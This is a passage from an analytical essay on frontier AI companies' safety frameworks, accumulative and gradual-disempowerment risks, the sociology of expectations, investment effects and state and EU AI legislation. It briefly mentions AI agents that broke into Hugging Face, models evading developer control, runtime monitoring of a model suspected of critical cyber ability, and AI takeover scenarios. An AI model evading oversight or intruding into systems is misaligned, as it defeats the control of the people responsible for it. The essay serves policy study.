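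Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also has thresholds for harmful manipulation. OpenAI returned to the subject in its own governance framework in May 2026, because European rules require it to assess this risk. But it set no levels for manipulation, said its approach was at an early stage and suggested that monitoring after release might work better than tests beforehand. That may well be true for influence operations, since the harm depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach.

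### Harm that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive view of existential risk from an accumulative one. In the decisive view, one extremely powerful system brings disaster abruptly. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as an example, because he holds that an existential catastrophe has to be one decisive moment, which excludes a series of lesser setbacks, however bad they are together. In the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

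A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose society starts with 100 units of resilience, each disruption costs it d units, and it regains r units before the next one. After n disruptions it has

R = 100 − n(d − r)

If each disruption removes 5 units of capacity (d) and society regains 3 afterward (r), a society that starts with 100 units has 28 left after 36 disruptions. A shock of 30 units, which society could have survived at the start, would now exceed what is left. A developer who examined each disruption separately would see the same modest loss of 5 every time. But if society regains all 5 units after each disruption, the damage never accumulates, so the argument depends on whether recovery keeps up.

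Kasirzadeh illustrates her view with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has damaged trust in government, and fake content has made sensible public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

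OpenAI's cybersecurity row covers the attack in this story, but no row covers the weakness that made it so destructive. Any threat model for cyberattacks depends on assumptions about the society under attack, because the same attack could fall below OpenAI's severity threshold in one decade and far above it in another.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that shocks travel quickly, but most economies also recovered within a few years, so it is evidence about r as well as d.

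She also considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, though she accepts that this would take significant work. Until such monitoring exists, a developer would struggle to write a threshold for accumulated harm, so OpenAI's measurability criterion has some justification.

The two views require different institutions. Kasirzadeh compares the controls needed for decisive risks to those on nuclear weapons, with central oversight and a rapid response. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She warns that specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophes currently work apart, which could let damage build up that neither group is watching for.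 She cites Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of the work on catastrophes.

### Losing influence without an attack

Kasirzadeh's story still needs a cyberattack to set off the collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe with no attack and no sudden jump in ability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work.
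2. If AI does the work more cheaply, the systems will need people less, and people will have less power over them.
3. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion.
4. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources at all, perhaps even the resources they need to survive.

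Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and that workers receive about 60% of national income. Businesses therefore have to please consumers, and governments depend on taxes from people's work. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

Competition would make the process hard to stop. A company that insisted on human judgement would lose customers to one that didn't. The economy could also grow quickly for years, so people who relied on the usual statistics would think all was well.

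Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence over society even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Refusals, jailbreak defences and secure weights would make no difference, because this scenario involves no attacker. The researchers conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

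The second step is the most open to doubt. Workers' share of income has stayed near 60% through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move to others, whereas AI may become better than people at nearly all mental work. That difference would matter, but it is a prediction about AI that doesn't yet exist. Even if it came true, people might keep their legal rights and vote to share the wealth. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that these rights would weaken once people lost their economic power.

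### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts of slow harm describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He reads them as including only feedback that makes things worse, and leaving out strikes, political movements and other conflicts that might slow AI down or change its direction. He argues that the history of technology is full of such reversals because people decide whether and how to use an invention.

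This criticism of the emphasis is fair but goes too far. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue, perhaps wrongly, that economic, political and cultural pressures would make this difficult.

Jedlička also doesn't think that conflict would make the future safe. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. If he is right, sudden and gradual harms are harder to separate than OpenAI's criteria imply, because a slow change can provoke an abrupt reaction.

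### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect gradual change but are much less worried about catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. After a method is invented, people still have to build useful products and organisations have to change how they work, which usually takes decades. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes would do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to adapt, and think they can keep control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

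In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and put more weight on inequality, concentration of power, the loss of social trust and the decline of democracy. These harms overlap with Kasirzadeh's list, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they would be very serious without threatening humanity's existence. They also think such harms could come from the ordinary workings of capitalism, without any attacker.

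Their remedy is resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from many kinds of trouble. This would raise r in the model above. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that could concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few points of failure. A framework that treats AI mainly as something dangerous to restrict could therefore worsen one slow harm while guarding against a sudden one.

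In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI was already spreading unusually fast because individuals could start using it without waiting for their employers. They also argued that automated research could speed up progress before the rest of society had adapted.

The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. OpenAI quickly adopted coding agents, which showed that slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection from what happens inside a laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage before anyone had adopted the research model. Yet Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

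Large jumps in ability don't by themselves refute their view, which is about how quickly abilities change the world. But the comparison with electricity becomes much weaker if AI systems can act on the world without waiting for organisations to adopt them.

### The case for a short list

A developer has good reasons to track only a few dangers. Each one needs a threat model, tests, thresholds and safeguards, and a developer that tried to do all this for twenty harms would probably do most of it badly. Its staff would also be under constant pressure to weaken the rules, since some model would always be over some threshold, and the framework might end up constraining nobody. Anthropic similarly says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

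Companies are also badly placed to manage some slow harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no defining event. Much of the work of managing it would have to happen "downstream", in how society introduces AI and makes sure that people can still meet their needs. Developers cannot do this by testing models, and few people would want them to run labour policy. It would also be dangerous to let companies decide which attempts at political persuasion are harmful.

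These arguments justify a short list of binding thresholds, but they don't justify ignoring all other risks, and keeping a list of those to research takes little effort. In 2023 OpenAI also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version of its framework dropped that heading. OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically, but Mowshowitz objects that updating a framework after a danger becomes known is no substitute for preparing for unknown ones.

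### What the other policies promise

All three companies say that other policies deal with harms outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic names its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google names its wider responsible AI practices. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the easiest to examine, because the company has covered it under both its safety framework and its other policies.

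| | A tracked risk at OpenAI | Persuasion since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests against thresholds set in advance | No thresholds |
| If a model is too capable | No release without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, a halt to development | No level of ability at which release has to wait |
| Whom the rules mainly restrict | OpenAI | Its users |
| After release | Monitoring, and new checks if safeguards fail | Monitoring, and investigations of misuse |

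These commitments are not comparable, because rules for users don't give the company a reason to delay a product. Such rules do have advantages, because they can apply to weak models as well as frontier ones and can deal with harms too small for any safety framework to cover. OpenAI's governance framework also includes a general promise not to release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and manipulation is among the risks it covers. Without levels, though, outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would find unacceptable.

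Usage rules help even less with gradual disempowerment, because the harm would come from uses that the rules allow and developers are paid for, such as a company replacing its managers with AI. Research on societal impacts could show that this was happening on a large scale, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a response to such a finding.

A developer could promise more than this without taking on a government's job. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic already plans to identify the most worrying threats, draft policies for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. It could commit to the same work on slow harms and publish the findings that would lead it to ask for new laws.

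## How expectations work and what they do to investment

A belief about the future can change what people do even if the belief is wrong. A company that expects its models to become good at cyberattacks will hire people to test for this and set aside computing power to guard against it. Investors who hear the same forecast may decide the company is worth more. Sociologists have studied such effects since the 1990s, mostly in other technologies, and some have recently begun to study them in AI.

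A shared statement about a technology's future is an expectation if it guides what people do now. An expectation is performative when it helps to bring about, or prevent, what it describes. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A warning that a flood will kill people can prevent those deaths by persuading everyone to leave.

A capability threshold might help to prevent a harm and also help to bring about the model that could cause it. OpenAI wants to prevent break-ins to hardened systems, so it describes a model that can carry them out. That description could also persuade investors and rivals that somebody will soon build such a model, which could help to bring it about. This second effect is plausible, but much harder to prove.

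### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente, who helped found the sociology of expectations, studied the development of membranes for filtering liquids and gases. The people he met worked on membranes partly because their competitors seemed to think the technology had a future, and they kept asking what Shell was planning and how far Californian companies had got. Their efforts then convinced others, and funding followed. One interviewee took van Lente's research as a good sign, reasoning that a field must matter if someone at a university was writing its history. The study led van Lente to doubt the common view that engineers start with a problem and look for a solution.

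Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, call this pattern the promise-requirement cycle. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone promises that a technology will be able to do something.
2. Funders, companies and researchers accept the promise and put it on their agendas.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. People who took the money have to deliver, and competitors feel that they can't afford to be left out.
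4. The resulting work makes the original promise more believable and supports the next one.

Borup and Konrad point out that the gap between the promise and what people are doing doesn't always close. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, likewise observes that early hype in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology often far exceeds the results.

A promise can attract resources long before anyone knows whether it is true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) examines how promises bring in the money, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely. Joly and Le Renard (2021) argue that promises also help many separate organisations coordinate by making the new technology look necessary. According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), promises matter most before a product reaches the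 market, when investors have to keep paying without proof that it is useful.

### Moore's law as a worked example

The best-known case is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Fairchild Semiconductor and later of Intel, made the original prediction in 1965. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) explains that Moore based the prediction on economics. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, until defects spoiled too many chips. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year, and Moore extended this trend from five data points. He predicted 65,000 components by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

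At that stage the forecast was only a promise. In 1975 Moore revised it to a doubling about every two years, and he later said of the revision, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it".

In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, used Moore's graphs in widely read articles for *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and had left out 1965 to 1968 because hardly any commercial chips came near that limit. Noyce's caption dropped this qualification, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

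Keeping up with the forecast became a requirement as the industry standardised. By the 1980s much of the money was in memory chips, which differed mainly in price. Manufacturers typically released a new generation with four times the capacity every two or three years, so a company that took five would have released an outdated product. Mollick describes companies building their production schedules around the trend.

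*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) provides the clearest evidence of planning. Intel couldn't keep up with Moore's law on its own, because it needed other companies to develop the materials and manufacturing equipment for each generation. Moore and his colleagues therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up national and later international roadmaps that set the direction and pace of innovation. A supplier that followed a roadmap was working to a deadline that began as a forecast, and each generation that arrived on time made the next date more credible.

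The two historians disagree about how deliberate this was. Lécuyer thinks Moore designed the law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Mollick thinks Moore revised it casually and did not consider his early estimates important. Moore's own recollection supports Mollick, but Moore may not be the best judge of his own motives when looking back on a prediction that became famous.

#### How much did the belief cause?

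The effect of Moore's forecast is easy to exaggerate. If Moore was right that nobody planned around it in 1975, the forecast contributed little to the first ten years of growth. Mollick gives other reasons for the steady pace after that, including foreign competition and production methods that needed few major breakthroughs.

The law also looks more accurate than it was because people kept changing it. Over ten years, the different versions imply very different amounts of growth:

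| Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|
| 12 months (Moore in 1965) | 1,024× |
| 18 months (a popular version) | about 100× |
| 24 months (Moore in 1975) | 32× |
| 26 months (Mollick's estimate for memory chips) | about 25× |

Mollick's estimate comes from 43 memory chips that went into production between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. The trend accounts for 76% of the variation in their density. Progress was therefore fairly regular, but these data can't show whether engineers' belief in Moore's law contributed to it. The roadmaps are better evidence of the belief's influence because they show how it reached people's plans.

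Mistaken expectations can also misdirect investment. Chipmakers expected photolithography, the use of light to print circuits, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, so some developed expensive alternatives. But engineers kept improving photolithography, and manufacturers were still using it when Mollick wrote in 2006.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

OpenAI's dated goals, such as an automated researcher by March 2028, are more like Moore's law than its thresholds are, because staff, rivals and suppliers can plan around a date. But OpenAI decides what counts as an automated researcher, whereas anyone with a microscope could check Moore's law by counting the components on a chip.

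A capability threshold has no date, and OpenAI doesn't promise to reach it. The threshold requires the company to have safeguards ready. Still, a company is unlikely to prepare for an ability it considers impossible, so its thresholds are some evidence of what it takes seriously.

### Two studies of imagined futures

Researchers who study larger visions of the future often use Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's idea of the sociotechnical imaginary. Jasanoff and Kim define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can deliver. They developed the idea through comparisons between countries, including one of the nuclear programmes of the United States and South Korea. While an expectation can be a single claim, such as a doubling every two years, an imaginary also includes a view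 of how people ought to live and who should be in charge.

#### Three groups and three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups that disagree about AI, using one text for each: *The Problem* by the nonprofit MIRI, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms. It examines each text's vision of the future, its view of society and values, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much control it leaves to people.

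| | Expected future | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity | Agree on international limits and build an "off switch" |
| Andreessen | Technology and markets bring growing abundance | Clear away regulation and pessimism |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequalities | Let affected communities lead research and refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three groups treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They think this narrows the range of policies that governments consider.

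The word "unless" weakens that conclusion. MIRI claims that disaster is likely unless there is an international agreement, and a person who makes that conditional prediction plainly thinks that people can still choose. The study is also small. One manifesto can't represent a whole movement, and people state their views most starkly in manifestos. The researchers acknowledge that they did not investigate how these ideas reach policymakers.

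Bareis and Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They described a "lock-in" effect, in which money already spent has to earn a return and promises already made have to come true. This is the third step of the promise-requirement cycle on a national scale.

#### Two rival companies

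*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines OpenAI and Anthropic through two essays by their chief executives. Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, in October. Barkett used close reading and critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how wording and omissions support someone's authority.

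The essays sound quite different, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer avoids sounding like a prophet, then makes sweeping predictions anyway. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" before predicting a doubled human lifespan.
- He presents powerful AI as the next stage of history, which makes particular business decisions look inevitable.
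- He admits that there are risks, but the admission doesn't change the optimistic conclusion.
- He makes his company seem indispensable without saying so.

Barkett calls the last move "implicit indispensability". Both essays describe a future that people can reach only with very powerful AI, and both writers run companies that build it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or what the company owes its investors, and Amodei's mentions Anthropic only twice. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the developers, which makes the companies' plans sound like everyone's.

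This is a perceptive reading, but the fourth claim is hard to test. Barkett treats silence about the company as a way of making it seem necessary, yet an essay that praised Anthropic on every page would have supported the same conclusion. A comparison with essays by people who want powerful AI but don't sell it would help. Barkett admits that no directly comparable company lacks the pattern, and that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity.

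Barkett also considers the simpler explanation that talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high and humanitarian language helps it with regulators. Barkett accepts this as a partial explanation, but argues that the essays also create the role of "authorized steward" that the chief executives then claim. The study has no evidence about readers, so it can't show that investors or the public accepted the claim.

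#### What this means for the frameworks

Neither study examined a safety framework, and the findings don't automatically apply to one. An imaginary is a vision of a desirable future, while the frameworks mostly describe futures that the companies want to avoid. A threshold in a framework can also stop a release, whereas a chief executive's essay doesn't oblige staff to do anything.

Anthropic's safety policy also differs from Amodei's essay by arguing openly for staying at the frontier, which the essay only hints at. The policy's case may be self-serving, but the difference matters for Barkett's argument because critics can challenge premises much more easily when they are stated.

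### Inside the companies: money for the named dangers

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, which is the best available figure for how much extra computing a named danger can require. Inference means running a model rather than training it. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The amount of added computing varies a lot between kinds of work.

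It is easy to misread the 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. But if monitored inference makes up a share m of a company's computing, then monitoring adds only

0.2 × m

to the total. If m is 30%, the company needs 6% more computing. Even if it did nothing but monitored inference, the monitors would use one-sixth of the enlarged total. The figure reflects OpenAI's internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and eWeek reported that the company won't pass the cost directly to customers.

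OpenAI's explanation of the new rules helps separate the effect of the threshold from that of the Hugging Face breach. Once the company suspected that Astra had Critical abilities, it went beyond its other new monitoring rules and required monitoring whenever that model uses tools, including outside training and tests. This expectation, together with a threshold written years earlier, was enough for OpenAI to commit computing power to monitoring.

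The same suspicion led to the stricter security that OpenAI announced for Astra. The company says the wider effort to secure its research has required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays". It has not said how much of the cost came from the breach and how much from the threshold.

After OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, the company no longer had a rule requiring it to spend money on persuasion tests before a release. The ability to test for a danger may also influence whether a framework covers it, because a company may prefer to list dangers that its staff already know how to test. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable makes that quite likely.

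Anthropic relies partly on public goals for its safety work. A published goal can protect a project when money is short, because outsiders can ask what happened to it, but it is a fairly weak requirement if it has no budget.

### Outside the companies: testers and investors

A threshold also creates work for outsiders, such as the firms that tested Astra and the METR staff who worked inside Anthropic. More thresholds would increase demand for testers and reviewers, regardless of who pays them.

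This could start a small promise-requirement cycle. The testers develop methods for the listed dangers, their results make those dangers more convincing, and their organisations then have a reason to want to keep the thresholds. Much of this is desirable, because good tests need experienced people. But a danger without a threshold has fewer specialists to argue that it matters, and can look less serious for that reason alone.

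#### What investors hear

Investors can't calculate the return on a machine that nobody has built. The sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that people in this position rely on "fictional expectations", accounts of the future that no one can check yet but that people find believable enough to act on. These expectations may turn out to be true.

How strongly people believe an expectation may depend on how close they are to the work. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that the people closest to the work and those most alienated from it were the least certain. The most confident were people in between, who were committed to the missiles but didn't produce the knowledge themselves. If AI is similar, the developers' testers and their fiercest critics will both doubt the test results, while many investors will be more confident.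 This is a guess based on missiles, and large investors can hire their own experts. But the history of Moore's graph shows how easily a claim can lose its qualifications as it reaches a wider audience.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which is also a safety threshold. An investor could reasonably fear the new dangers and the cost of controlling them, yet also be enthusiastic because Anthropic seemed about to pull ahead of everyone else.

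The formal documents for a sale of shares or bonds are a good place to look for this, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. A threshold that appears in a list of risks, beside an estimate of what a halt would cost, works mainly as a warning, while one that appears in a description of the company's technical lead works as a selling point.

#### Borrowed money

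Companies find it much harder to abandon a promise once they have borrowed money to keep it. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected.

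Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% interest to build data centres. It owes $50 million a month in interest whether or not it can release its next model. A two-week halt would cost little relative to its whole business, but a year-long halt would cost $600 million in interest, plus lost sales. The safety framework may still require the company to stop, but the loan gives it a financial reason to conclude that stopping isn't necessary.

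The Bank's warning was about financial stability and would apply even if no company had a safety framework. Cloud companies, rather than specialised developers such as Anthropic, are also doing much of the borrowing. The warning is therefore evidence of how much now depends on expectations about AI, but not of whether the frameworks created them.

### Would the capital have come anyway?

Most of the investment in AI would probably have happened without the safety frameworks. Investors have far better reasons to put money into AI than a framework's description of what a model might do one day. Anthropic and OpenAI each take in billions of dollars of revenue a quarter. Brown and Michael's argument about promises applies most strongly to products that nobody can buy yet, and these companies already have many customers. The timing also counts against a large effect, because ChatGPT came out in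 2022 and Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023.

A framework could put investors off, because safeguards are expensive and halting development, as the company promises to do under certain conditions, would lose money. But some investors may feel safer with a company that has planned for disasters. The threshold could therefore attract investors while the promise attached to it deters them, and the two effects could nearly cancel out even if both were large.

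The main argument for taking the effect seriously is that companies respond to one another. Suppose each developer spends s on new models. It would spend a for its own reasons, and it adds b dollars for every dollar it expects a typical rival to spend. If the developers are all alike and their expectations are correct, then

s = a + bs, so s = a / (1 − b)

If a is $10 billion and b is 0.8, each company spends $50 billion, five times what it would have spent without rivals. If a framework made the future look slightly more valuable and so raised a by $100 million, each company would spend $500 million more. Rivalry makes the framework's effect five times larger, but the increase is still only 1% of total spending.

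#### How to find out

Comparing investment in a company before and after it publishes a framework would reveal very little about the framework's effect. If a developer raised $10 billion in the year before and $20 billion in the year after, while a similar developer without a framework went from $10 billion to $19 billion, the framework could explain at most about $1 billion of the increase. Researchers would need a comparison company like this, which would be hard to find now that frameworks are an industry norm.

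Revisions to safety frameworks may be more useful for studying how investors respond to them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause but kept a threshold for automated research. If investors had disliked the promise, they would probably have offered better terms after it was withdrawn. But Anthropic was also releasing new models and growing quickly, which could have improved its terms too, so one revision at one company couldn't settle the question. Researchers would need many revisions, with exact dates and records of what investors knew.

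An experiment could separate the two effects more cleanly. Researchers could give professional investors descriptions of an imaginary developer that were identical except for two details, chosen at random: whether the company expected its models to reach a dangerous level of ability, and whether it promised to halt if they did. The investors would then say what the company was worth. With invented results, on a scale where the plain description scores 100, the averages might look like this:

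| | No promise to halt | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability expected | 100 | 96 |
| Dangerous ability expected | 112 | 107 |

Here the expected ability adds 11 or 12 points, while the promise subtracts 4 or 5. A researcher who compared only the full framework with no framework would find a gain of 7 points and miss that the two parts have opposite effects.

Neither Barkett nor Oldenburg and Papyshev attempted such an experiment, since they studied texts and had no data on investors. The experiment would have limits too, because people are more careful when investing real money than when judging imaginary companies. Records from actual deals, such as the memos in which funds explain their decisions, could show whether investors mentioned a safety threshold at all and, if so, whether they saw it as a danger or a reason to invest.

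## How the assumptions pass into regulation

Legislatures often publish the reasons for their decisions. California's committee papers give direct evidence of how parts of the companies' safety frameworks got into law, and of what legislators removed after industry groups objected.

Three texts matter most:

- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).
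- **New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of it, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.
- **The European Union.** The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier the European Commission had published a code explaining how to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its safety and security chapter. Companies can choose whether to sign, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a Dutch policy analysis, describes signing as the default way to show compliance.

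### What the three texts require

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Same | Normally those above 10²⁵ operations, though regulators can use other criteria |
| Companies with the full duties | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
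| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | Large effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale; no fixed number |
| Framework | Write it, publish it and follow it | Same, but "in detail" | Companies that sign the Code create, implement and update one |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

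In both states, the incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

Because of the last condition, the state definition seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal closely directs the model. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, covers models that help people attack computers. An earlier draft in California had covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

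The Code requires companies to deal with four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither state law covers manipulation, but both cover at least part of the other three.

### Evidence from the drafting records

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to describe their tests and safeguards, but not their capability thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, explains why legislators added thresholds to the requirements. It quotes Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The committee's staff noted that thresholds were "ubiquitous" among developers, and argued that outside experts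 could check a company's claims by testing models against them. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to the change.

The committee took its initial revenue threshold of $100 million from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

Anthropic supported the bill and told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The final law includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislators repeated this finding almost word for word.

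Much of the industry opposed the bill, however, and legislators made concessions. Besides raising the revenue threshold, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made risk assessments of internal use confidential, according to the committee's analysis of 11 September 2025. Companies thus influenced the law both through their published frameworks, which supplied much of its structure, and through trade groups, whose objections led legislators to remove some of the means of checking compliance.

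New York's RAISE Act takes much of its wording from California's law, so the agreement between the two states is not independent support for California's approach. The first version of the act defined a large developer by computing power and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace the whole text with California's. The compromise kept some of New York's own provisions. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and fund a new office that oversees them.

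The evidence that companies' assumptions passed into regulation is weaker for Europe. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the nine-month drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) invited another round of comments by 30 March 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's safety measures with what companies already did. This comparison can show that the measures had precedents, but not that the drafters took them from companies, because drafters and companies could have drawn on the same outside researchers.

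### Which assumptions the laws kept

| Assumption | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation tracks progress | Kept, to decide which models count | Kept, with a lower line and other possible criteria |
| A few large developers matter most | Strengthened by the revenue line | Weaker, with no revenue line |
| Harm comes as an event | Kept, with much lower numbers | Largely dropped from the legal definition |
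| The main checks belong at release | Changed to include internal use | Changed in the Code, disputed under the Act |
| Companies set their own thresholds | Kept | Kept, but regulators can challenge the result |

The states also dropped the assumption, shared by all three developers, that automated AI research needs a separate threshold. Their laws set none, although a company may include one in its own framework.

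#### Computation

The committee credits the compute threshold to the EU's AI Act, a vetoed Californian bill called SB 1047, and a working group of experts that Newsom set up after the veto. Legislators did not take it from the companies' current frameworks. Anthropic had stopped using multiples of effective compute to schedule its tests, and OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

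The working group recommended that, if legislators used a computation threshold at all, they should treat it as an easy first filter. SB 53 roughly follows this advice. The threshold determines which companies have to write a framework, and the framework then covers what their models can do. A company can also calculate in advance whether a planned model will cross the threshold, but it can't calculate whether the model will have a particular ability.

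But a fixed line covers less and less as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's illustrative baseline, they become three times as efficient each year. A model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in September 2025 would then need, t years later, only

10²⁶ / 3^t operations

After about two years and one month, training an equally capable model takes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model that could help a terrorist in 2025 would be just as dangerous in 2027, but a company that built one like it might no longer have to publish anything about it.

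California's count of training computation sensibly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since so much progress now comes after pretraining. It doesn't mention the computation a stronger model uses to generate training data for a weaker one, so a distilled model could be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

#### Large developers

A start-up could raise $5 billion, train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and take in $100 million of revenue in its first year. SB 53 would require it to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and the languages it supports, but not to write a safety framework, however dangerous the model is. If a large company controls the start-up, the parent's revenue counts too, so the start-up may have to write one.

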